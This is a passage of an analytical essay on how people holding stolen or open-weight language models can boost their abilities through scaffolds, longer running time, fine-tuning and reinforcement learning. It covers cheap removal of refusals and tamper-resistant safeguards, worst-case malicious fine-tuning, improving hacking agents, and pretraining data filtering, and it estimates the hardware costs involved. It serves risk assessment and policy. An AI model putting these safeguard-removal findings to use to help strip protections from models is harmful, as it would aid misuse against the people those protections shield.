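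A scaffold also spreads more easily than a model. Goemans and colleagues point out that once people know how to build one, that knowledge circulates freely, whereas a closed model stays with its developer. One skilled person can publish an improvement that thousands of less skilled people then apply to copies of a model they already have.

There is very little evidence on asset gain because those who hold such assets keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest that it could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for gains from specialised data equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute. But such figures come from fine-tuning on public data, and some rely on extrapolations that Davidson and colleagues distrusted. Only the few actors with such assets can benefit from asset gain, so it matters far more for a government with a stolen model than for a member of the public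 with a downloaded one.

### What longer running time is worth

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on running time than comparisons between rival models can, because it compares each model with itself at different budgets. The team, mostly from AISI, ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 on tests of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. The scaffold summarised older text as it accumulated, and the model could submit an answer up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. The team added earlier AISI data from two sets of hacking tasks, with attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

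Performance rose substantially with larger budgets on the hacking tasks, difficult mathematics, expert questions and command-line work, and less on other benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. Testers who use only one small budget will therefore tend to underestimate newer models more than they did older ones.

The study tested only closed models, so it supports the claim about escaped copies only by analogy, though there is no obvious reason why running time should stop helping once a copy leaves its developer. A larger worry is that, outside a test, a model gets feedback on whether its answer is right only if the task itself provides it. Hacking tasks often do, because an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as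 a lower bound on what people could get out of these models.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system kept improving across that range. Making more independent attempts and keeping the best provides a baseline for their rate of improvement. The study scores results with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. If one person makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that the best attempt comes from the larger batch, so ten times the token budget always adds 400 points. The agents at first gained more than this from a larger budget by building on their own earlier work. At larger budgets they gained less, and starting several shorter sessions worked better than prolonging one. Overall, their progress was at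 best proportional to the logarithm of the tokens used, so each further step of the same size takes about ten times as many tokens as the one before.

Extra computing may also help people attacking with an old model more than people defending with one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as their budgets grew. More spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark that simulates a security team's investigations. One benchmark on each side is not enough to show that this holds generally, and the paper warns against concluding that spending never helps defenders.

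### How much the scaffold matters

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed results that developers had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved between 168 and 317 of the problems across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. One company submitted the same model with three successive versions of its scaffold, which solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

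Across 20 combinations of models and scaffolds that overlapped enough for comparison, Liu and colleagues estimated a gap of 37.6 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds and 47.9 between the best and worst models. They stress that this is an association and doesn't show what effect a scaffold has. The teams with the best scaffolds may also have tuned them hardest to the model or the benchmark. The leaderboard's labels are also inconsistent about dates, so some entries under one model's name may have used different versions of it.

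*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a separate comparison that showed an effect of similar size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified when testers put little effort into improving its performance and 62.2% when they put in a great deal.

Total scores can also hide differences in which tasks an agent solves. In *ReCreate* (2026), the same model worked on a set of software problems with five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, and only 52 were solved by all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

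Luck accounts for some of this. Five runs with the *same* scaffold would also solve more problems between them than any one run did, as the formula for repeated attempts implies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used a statistical model to separate these sources of variation and estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold alters which tasks get solved more than changing the model does. This is reasonable but far from conclusive evidence of a real effect. The effect matters when testing for dangerous abilities because an attacker needs only one scaffold that works.

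### A cheap improvement to a hacking agent

Most of the studies above used whatever scaffolds and budgets were available. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone could improve a hacking agent with a small fixed budget and no outside help, which is much closer to the question about escaped weights.

The agent combined Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, with an existing scaffold for hacking competitions. In these competitions, known as capture the flag, players defeat a security measure to find a hidden piece of text. The main test used 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students, and the researchers set aside another 54 for practice. With one attempt per task and up to 20 rounds of action, the agent had an average success rate of 58%.

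Wei and colleagues then tried five ways of improving the model's performance: more attempts, more rounds within an attempt, letting the model revise its own instructions after a failure, letting it redesign its own scaffold, and fine-tuning it on its own successes. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. Each method had a budget of eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. The best score was over 0.81, more than 40% above the baseline, or about eight more of the 36 tasks.

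Revising the instructions worked best, ahead of repeating the attempt. More attempts and more rounds also helped a good deal, but with diminishing returns, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same command. The agent's prospects were much better where it could start over after a failure. Many real targets don't allow that. For example, a login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords.

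The headline figure compares a single attempt with a process that includes several, so a tester who had allowed ten attempts from the start would have seen part of the improvement anyway. The tasks were also meant for teenagers, and the result doesn't show that $36 would turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. But the team did not need a better model or expert advice, and a criminal group could spend far more than it did.

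### What a test before release can measure

A test before release can use only the enhancements that exist at the time, so Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best ones available and treating the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers usually try to anticipate later improvements, but doubt that they can foresee them all.

Tests have covered only some of these possibilities. Wei and colleagues compared their own methods with those in several official test reports on hacking ability. OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 attempts per task, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30. The British and American government institutes gave OpenAI's o1 ten attempts and up to 100 rounds. None of these testers let the model rewrite its own prompts or improve its own scaffold. The reports date from 2024 and 2025, and testers have since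 raised their budgets, as the AISI study shows. But AISI's main experiment used only one simple scaffold, of a common type called ReAct. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold of that type performed worst of four for all three models tested on a customer-service benchmark, though with only 15 tasks.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for gains that no test has measured. The developer works out what level of ability would be dangerous, then applies its protective measures at a lower level. If later enhancements raise the model's ability by less than the gap between the two levels, the model stays below the dangerous one.

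Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a test task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold for stronger protection if it passed half the tasks. The 10% bar makes sense because someone who can make ten independent attempts at that success rate, and can recognise a good result, will succeed about 65% of the time.

Goemans and colleagues report that developers have more recently begun to ask what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. They say Anthropic and Google DeepMind are investing in forecasts of later gains, but that safety decisions cannot yet rely heavily on these forecasts. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, so they are well placed to know. The practice they describe is a way of testing, and they do not name a company that sets aside a fixed margin for future enhancements.

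Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. If a developer expected later enhancements to improve a model as much as ten times the training compute would, it could apply the safeguards it would want for a model trained with that much compute. But it would have to base that figure on estimates like those of 2023, which vary by task and don't show how enhancements combine. If the buffer is too small, it fails without warning. Making it too large keeps harmless models from people who would benefit from them.

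Davidson and colleagues note that the buffer can be smaller for closed models if the developer monitors use of the model and intervenes when a dangerous enhancement appears. Goemans and colleagues also recommend retesting models when new techniques come out. Open-weight models need the largest buffer because the developer has no safeguards left to tighten, so the buffer has to cover everything anyone will do with the model for as long as the danger lasts.

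Some laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that such a threshold may miss the source of a system's abilities when the gains come from running the model for longer.

### Better base models still matter more

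Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model limits what any scaffold or amount of running time can achieve. Many of the most impressive agents, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 49.0% to 73.2%. The best of the nine scaffolds that Liu and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 63.4%, still about ten points below Claude Opus 4's score.

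Scaffolds also seem to make less difference to newer models, at least on this benchmark. In the survey's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. This may be partly because scores near the top of a benchmark have little room to differ. Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to matter less as models improve, but think complex scaffolds may matter more, because only a capable model can make good use of them.

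They answer the objection by saying that as widely available ability rises, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the highest ability remains at the frontier. For misuse, this answer is sound. Whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network depends on the model and the network. A better model elsewhere makes no difference to the hospital unless its defenders are using it.

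The objection is stronger against the claim that someone with an old copy could keep up with the leading developers. Those developers can also use almost every technique described here, and they can apply it to better models. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from an enhancement, and in the AISI study newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. Someone who adopts each new scaffold for a stolen model will make it more capable, but may still fall further behind the frontier every year and would have to change the weights to catch up.

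## How further training improves a released model

Unlike prompts, scaffolds and longer runs, further training changes a model's weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can do it, but a customer of a closed service can do it only on the developer's terms, if at all. Some developers fine-tune their models for customers, but on their own machines, where they can inspect the training data and keep the resulting weights.

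Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools, solve harder problems and refuse harmful requests. Someone who obtains the weights can continue either stage from where the developer stopped.

The simplest way to improve a released model is to fine-tune it on examples, such as documents about a subject or questions paired with good answers. People or a stronger model can write the answers. Training on a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation.

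Reinforcement learning does not need written answers. The model attempts each task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the model makes *n* attempts *y*₁ … *y*ₙ at a task *x*, with scores *R*₁ … *R*ₙ and an average score of *R̄*. A common method adjusts the weights to increase

Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability the model gives to an attempt. Training makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the brackets are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and gets 16 attempts at a task, will learn nothing from it about 98% of the time. Trainers can soften this by giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks, but reinforcement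 learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do now and then. It also needs a reliable way to score attempts. Programming and hacking exercises have one, because a computer can check the result, but most laboratory work does not.

### The low cost of removing refusals

Since post-training is what teaches a model to refuse, more of it can undo the lesson. AISI's finding that a few dozen examples and some minutes of work are enough fits other measurements. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, report that outsiders could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after a small batch of examples.)

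OpenAI measured the effect of further training on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that this training brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The released version scored zero on one set of biology questions because it declined to answer them, so testing that version alone would have revealed almost nothing about what the model knew. After training that removed the refusals and taught it more biology, the model beat the human experts' score.

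Refusals may be easy to remove because the training that adds them changes so little in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Even training with no harmful purpose can damage the wrapper. *Deep Ignorance* reports that one of the best existing methods for suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

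Some companies remove refusals openly and for reasons many people would approve of. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a modified version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which had avoided questions about Taiwan, the Tiananmen Square massacre and other topics sensitive to the Chinese government. According to eWeek's *Perplexity 1776 Model Fixes DeepSeek-R1’s “Refusal to Respond to Sensitive Topics”*, Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such topics, trained the model to answer questions about them, and said its reasoning had not suffered. Perplexity did not claim to have made the model more capable.

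### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Raising a model's ability usually takes much more training than removing its refusals. Moonshot's two models of 2026 show unusually directly how much a single base model can gain from further training. The company launched Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro about fourteen weeks later, on 23 October. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes the newer model as a post-trained version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute." The company ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. The two models are the same size, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November.

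The table compares scores from Moonshot's July announcement of K3 with those in its later reports, for tests whose names stayed the same. It also includes one independent ranking, from Agent Arena. Moonshot reported all the other scores.

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Whose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Kimi Code Bench 2.0) | 72.9 | 77.1 | Moonshot's |
| Long programming projects (Kimi Code Bench 3.0) | 55.95 | 61.2 | Moonshot's |
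| Visual perception (PerceptionBench) | 58.5 | 68.3 | Moonshot's |
| False claims on a stress test (lower is better) | 23.4 | 8.3 | Moonshot's |
| Exploiting real software flaws | 33.3 | 81.0 | Moonshot's |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), no tools | 43.5 | 51.1 | Public |
| The same, with tools | 56.0 | 70.0 | Public |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 93.5 | 94.2 | Public |
| Finding facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 92.1 | Public |
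| Hard visual puzzles with programming tools (ZeroBench), best of five | 41 | 63 | Public |
| Real users' tasks (Agent Arena), relative to the average model | +0.9% | +5.1% | Arena's |

The gains vary by benchmark. K3 already scored above 90 on GPQA-Diamond and BrowseComp, so further training could add little there. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro gained about 8 points without tools and 14 with them. The larger gain with tools would be expected if much of the training taught the model to use them well.

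Agent Arena provides the best evidence that the improvement holds outside Moonshot's own tests. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, it ranks models by signs of success and failure in real work sessions, including users' confirmations, complaints and corrections, and errors in the commands the model runs. From more than 17,500 sessions, Arena estimated that K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3. The largest change was in running commands without errors, which rose from 4.5% below average for K3 to 7.9% above average for K3.1 Pro. The new model ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall.

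Other comparisons between the two launches can mislead. K3 scored 77.8 on a test called Program Bench and K3.1 Pro scored 31.5, but the drop does not mean the model became worse at programming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the launch, points out that Moonshot had switched from the raw score to a pass mark of its own choosing. On another test, APEX-Agents, the score rose from 37.6 to 69.4. The scores Moonshot listed for Anthropic's and Zhipu's newest models were also more than 20 points above those of their predecessors, so the test or its scoring had probably changed. Moonshot ran most of K3's programming tests with its own scaffold, and according to Maier it ran K3.1 Pro mostly in Anthropic's, so part of any gain could come from the scaffold.

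Moonshot claims "consistent gains in every domain," but its figures include at least one exception. K3 scored 36.6 on PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can train other models, and K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 on a newer version of the benchmark. The extra training did not visibly raise the ability that matters most for the claim that escaped models could improve themselves.

ITHome reports that, in addition to the reinforcement learning, Moonshot replaced some of the model's attention layers with a design that needs less computing to process long inputs. Attention layers are the parts of the network that let each token draw on earlier ones. Moonshot has not said how much computing the extra training took, so outsiders cannot work out how much was needed for each point of improvement.

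Moonshot had also trained its earlier model K2.6 further for programming. This raised its score on Kimi Code Bench from 50.9 to 62.0, according to labindex's *kimi k2.7 code*, which collects scores that developers report themselves. K3, a new base with almost three times as many weights, scored 72.9, and further training of that base brought the score to 77.1. If the benchmark stayed the same, the two rounds of further training together added more points than the move to K3 did (15.3 against 10.9), although K3 had also had its own post-training.

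By October, July's tests were a badly outdated guide to what the K3 base could do, especially in hacking. But the developer made the improvements, and it had the original training software, staff who knew the model, and tasks for hundreds of domains. People who had downloaded K3 got the improvements by downloading K3.1 Pro, without training anything themselves. Someone with a stolen closed model gets no such updates.

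The gain kept K3.1 Pro near the top only briefly. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) puts the new model ahead of even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored 55, fourth among 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December the model trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points.

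### What outsiders have added

Outsiders often fine-tune open-weight models, but cleanly measuring how much ability they add requires comparing the same base model before and after. Many of the published figures don't come from such a comparison. One example is the figure for WhiteRabbitNeo, a free model that its makers trained for both attack and defence in cybersecurity and deliberately left without refusals. In a press release, WhiteRabbitNeo (2024) credited a larger training set, 1.7 million examples instead of 100,000, with raising the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 75 to 85.36.

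That comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning helped, because the new version used a different base, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, described in the same press release as a top performer on HumanEval. Much of the rise may have come from Qwen, and a test of writing short programs doesn't measure hacking. The release does show that the makers of such projects can keep their data and use it to fine-tune a better base whenever someone publishes one, so they benefit from progress they could never have paid for.

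The experiment by Wei and colleagues, which improved a hacking agent for under $36, is a cleaner test because it kept the same base model, but most of its best results came from methods that did not change the model's weights. OpenAI took the role of a far richer outsider to find out what one could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues studied what a capable attacker could do with the model by training it further. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not afford to build a similar model from scratch. The OpenAI team trained the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion weights, separately for biology and for hacking, using the company's best internal methods. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

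For biology, the team removed the refusals, trained the model to search the web while working on a problem, and gave it specialist questions, some of them new. The model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it answered questions it had previously refused and could use the browser. Compared with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of the four main tests and lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

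In separate tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which the company defines in its safety policy as the ability to significantly help a novice make a known biological threat.

The hacking results were much weaker. After the team trained the model on 264 competition challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On five simulated networks that required chaining many steps, every model tested, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose among several next moves added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that gpt-oss would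 need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so further training on hacking alone could improve it little. This may help explain why Wei and colleagues got a much larger gain for a tiny fraction of the budget. They started with an older model with more room to improve, used tasks for high-school students, and allowed the model extra attempts.

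By contrast, K3.1 Pro's base model improved with further training even though it too had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Moonshot trained it broadly, on a scale that it does not disclose, and its hacking ability rose along with its other abilities. The two cases suggest that a modest amount of specialised training adds little to a well-trained model, while a large amount of general training can add a lot. An outsider can more easily afford the modest specialised training.

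OpenAI used the study in deciding to release gpt-oss, so it had a stake in the answer. The study also has limits, which the researchers acknowledge. They used fairly small specialist datasets and simple scaffolds, and they did not resume pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher with retraining. Higher scores for those models would make gpt-oss look like a smaller addition to what was already public, but would make the public models together look more dangerous.

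Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds. If every new open-weight model is just slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, but a series of such releases can still reach a dangerous level. They thought even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level, which is one reason not to apply a result from 2025 to the much stronger base models of late 2026.

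### Filtering the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model is still able to do what it refuses to do. A developer could try to avoid this by leaving the relevant texts out of the training data, so that the model never learns the ability. An outsider would then have to teach it to the model, which should take more work than removing refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which made up 8 to 9% of the collection. The strong version dropped them all. In the weaker version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

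The team tested the filtered models on a public multiple-choice test of biology that is close to weapons work but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed the questions that models could guess and ran a second version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

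The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 specialist documents. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text had quickly undone one of those methods, but it had no effect on the filtered models because they had never learned the missing material.

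The attack was cheap in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $150 at the hourly price in Wei and colleagues' experiment. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to train for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands more. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource. Making the test and its accompanying documents reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. If they are right, filtering protects well against hobbyists but poorly against a government with its own weapons research.

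Filtering also fails if the user supplies the information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models used it well. An additional safeguard made them worse at this, but none of the defenses the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. The researchers reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project, in which an agent might find and combine hundreds of documents.

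In one experiment, the team went beyond filtering and trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the truth even harder to restore. Instead, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering out only part of the pretraining data on a subject seems to achieve very little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology collections roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. A large model apparently learns most of what it needs from the half that remains.

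The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, and weaker than other open models of their size, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model that can work out facts it has not read. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not a general tendency, because other teams found that removing toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. Hacking fits neither description well, because much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a different purpose.

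### Moonshot's cuts to hacking data

According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this ability to security material in its general data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public version but kept ordinary programming tasks. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot did not want the published model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

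Moonshot used an unpublished test to measure the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program, and must use the flaw to run its own code. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released version still scored almost 48 points higher than K3.

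Even the 9.5 points may be partly due to chance. Moonshot also reported 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 57.1% for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. All five percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7, 18 and 12 solved. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the filtering, a difference that chance could easily produce. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

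The result looks better against Moonshot's stated aim, because the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test and the released one did not. In ITHome's table, K3.1 Pro scored well below the leading closed models on two other hacking benchmarks. It scored 74.7 on ExploitBench and 20.7 on ExploitGym, compared with 100 and 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra. But K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of Moonshot's own tasks, which makes it a strong tool in absolute terms.

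Moonshot's comparison shows what the filtered model can do as released, but not whether fine-tuning would restore what the filtering removed. Constantin and Maier both wrote before the weights came out, and neither reports a test of this. Anyone with enough hardware has been able to test this since early November.

There are reasons to expect the ability to return more easily than the biology knowledge did in *Deep Ignorance*. The cuts Moonshot describes were to the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever its base model learned about security in pretraining. It already succeeds at most of the tasks, which gives reinforcement learning many successful attempts to learn from. Training material is also easier to find because hacking competitions publish their challenges, and a computer can score the attempts. However, OpenAI's team had all of these advantages except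 the high initial success rate, and its specialised training barely improved gpt-oss.

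## What limits improvement by those who hold the weights

Moonshot had the chips, engineers and training tasks to improve Kimi K3. Most people who hold a copy of a model's weights lack at least one of these, and how far they can improve the model depends largely on whether they can buy what they lack or do without it.

### Hardware for one copy and for thousands

Kimi K3.1 Pro makes a good example because its size is public: 2.8 trillion weights, the same as K3, or about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights are in its own memory, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes. The number of chips needed just to hold the weights is therefore:

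- 5,600 ÷ 80 = 70 at 16 bits
- 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so 18, at 4 bits

The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so three servers, or 24 chips, is a reasonable minimum for the compressed model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that train other models, puts the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour. At $3, the 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day.

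Someone who wants 5,000 agents working at once does not need 5,000 such sets, which would mean 120,000 chips, because one loaded copy can handle many sessions in parallel. K3.1 Pro also uses only part of its network for each token, about 104 billion weights according to ITHome. Each of those weights takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips spend a tenth of that capacity on useful work, which is only a guess, 24 of them produce

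24 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 11,400 tokens a second

That is enough for about 230 sessions at 50 tokens a second each. Running 5,000 sessions would take 22 sets, or 528 chips, and cost about $14 million a year. Long sessions need more memory, so the real number of chips could be several times higher. Even so, a small group could afford to run one copy, and a company of moderate size thousands of sessions.

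### When running the model costs more than training it

These running costs reduce the value of a stolen model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, considers a scenario in which training compute stays near the level of GPT-4 while developers get further gains by using 100 times as much compute to run their models. The weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and at the scale of leading companies that would cost much more than the training. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become both less useful and less dangerous for the same reason.

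His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase is worth about 25 times the training compute. A thief who could not afford that hundredfold increase would have a model that performed as if its developer had trained it with one twenty-fifth of the compute.

The argument is weakest for misuse. Ord points out that someone could devote an enormous amount of running time to a few important tasks, and an attacker may have only a few such tasks. His premise about training is also dated, since Moonshot's base models nearly tripled in size between K2.6 and K3.

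Developers can also use inference compute *during* training, which Ord treats as a separate scenario. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its network would have chosen unaided, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the cycle. The finished network plays better than it did before training, even without the search. A thief who took such a network would benefit from all that computing without having to do it. K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning also put the results of a great deal of inference compute into its weights.

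Another reply to Ord is that the cost of running a model of fixed ability keeps falling. If it fell fourfold a year, the rate he gives for training costs, the decline would offset a hundredfold burden in about 3.3 years. Cheaper chips, compression and better software help someone who keeps using the same weights. But part of the fall comes from newer, smaller models that match the old one, and a sensible thief would switch to one of those. Falling costs therefore make a given ability more widely available but don't necessarily make a stolen copy more valuable.

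### Chips for further training

Training a model takes more hardware than running it. Adjusting every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. For 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 45 terabytes, the memory of about 560 H100s, which would cost about $40,000 a day.

A much cheaper method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that spent less than $200 using it to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. LoRA can also teach a model new skills, but reinforcement learning still requires the same computing to produce and score the model's attempts.

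Building a better base model costs far more, and the final training run is only a small part of that cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for the experiments behind that model, but must pay for new ones to improve on it much further.

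DeepSeek shows how much chips matter even to a highly skilled follower. In July 2026, Chinese media published remarks that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly made to investors. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he called computing power the biggest constraint and said the main gap with the United States was in access to resources, not know-how.

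OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the meeting to 20 May and gives Liang's numbers. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H generation, which includes the H100. Liang said he would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s to train a model that uses about 800 billion weights per token, nearly eight times as many as K3.1 Pro. Huawei could supply only 16,000 chips, 8% of the 200,000 he would need. According to Transformer, he expected Huawei's shortage to last at least three years.

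If 20,000 H100s worked as efficiently as in the estimate above, they could run well over 100,000 sessions of K3.1 Pro at once. A company can therefore have enough chips to run the best open-weight models on a huge scale but far too few to train a much larger one.

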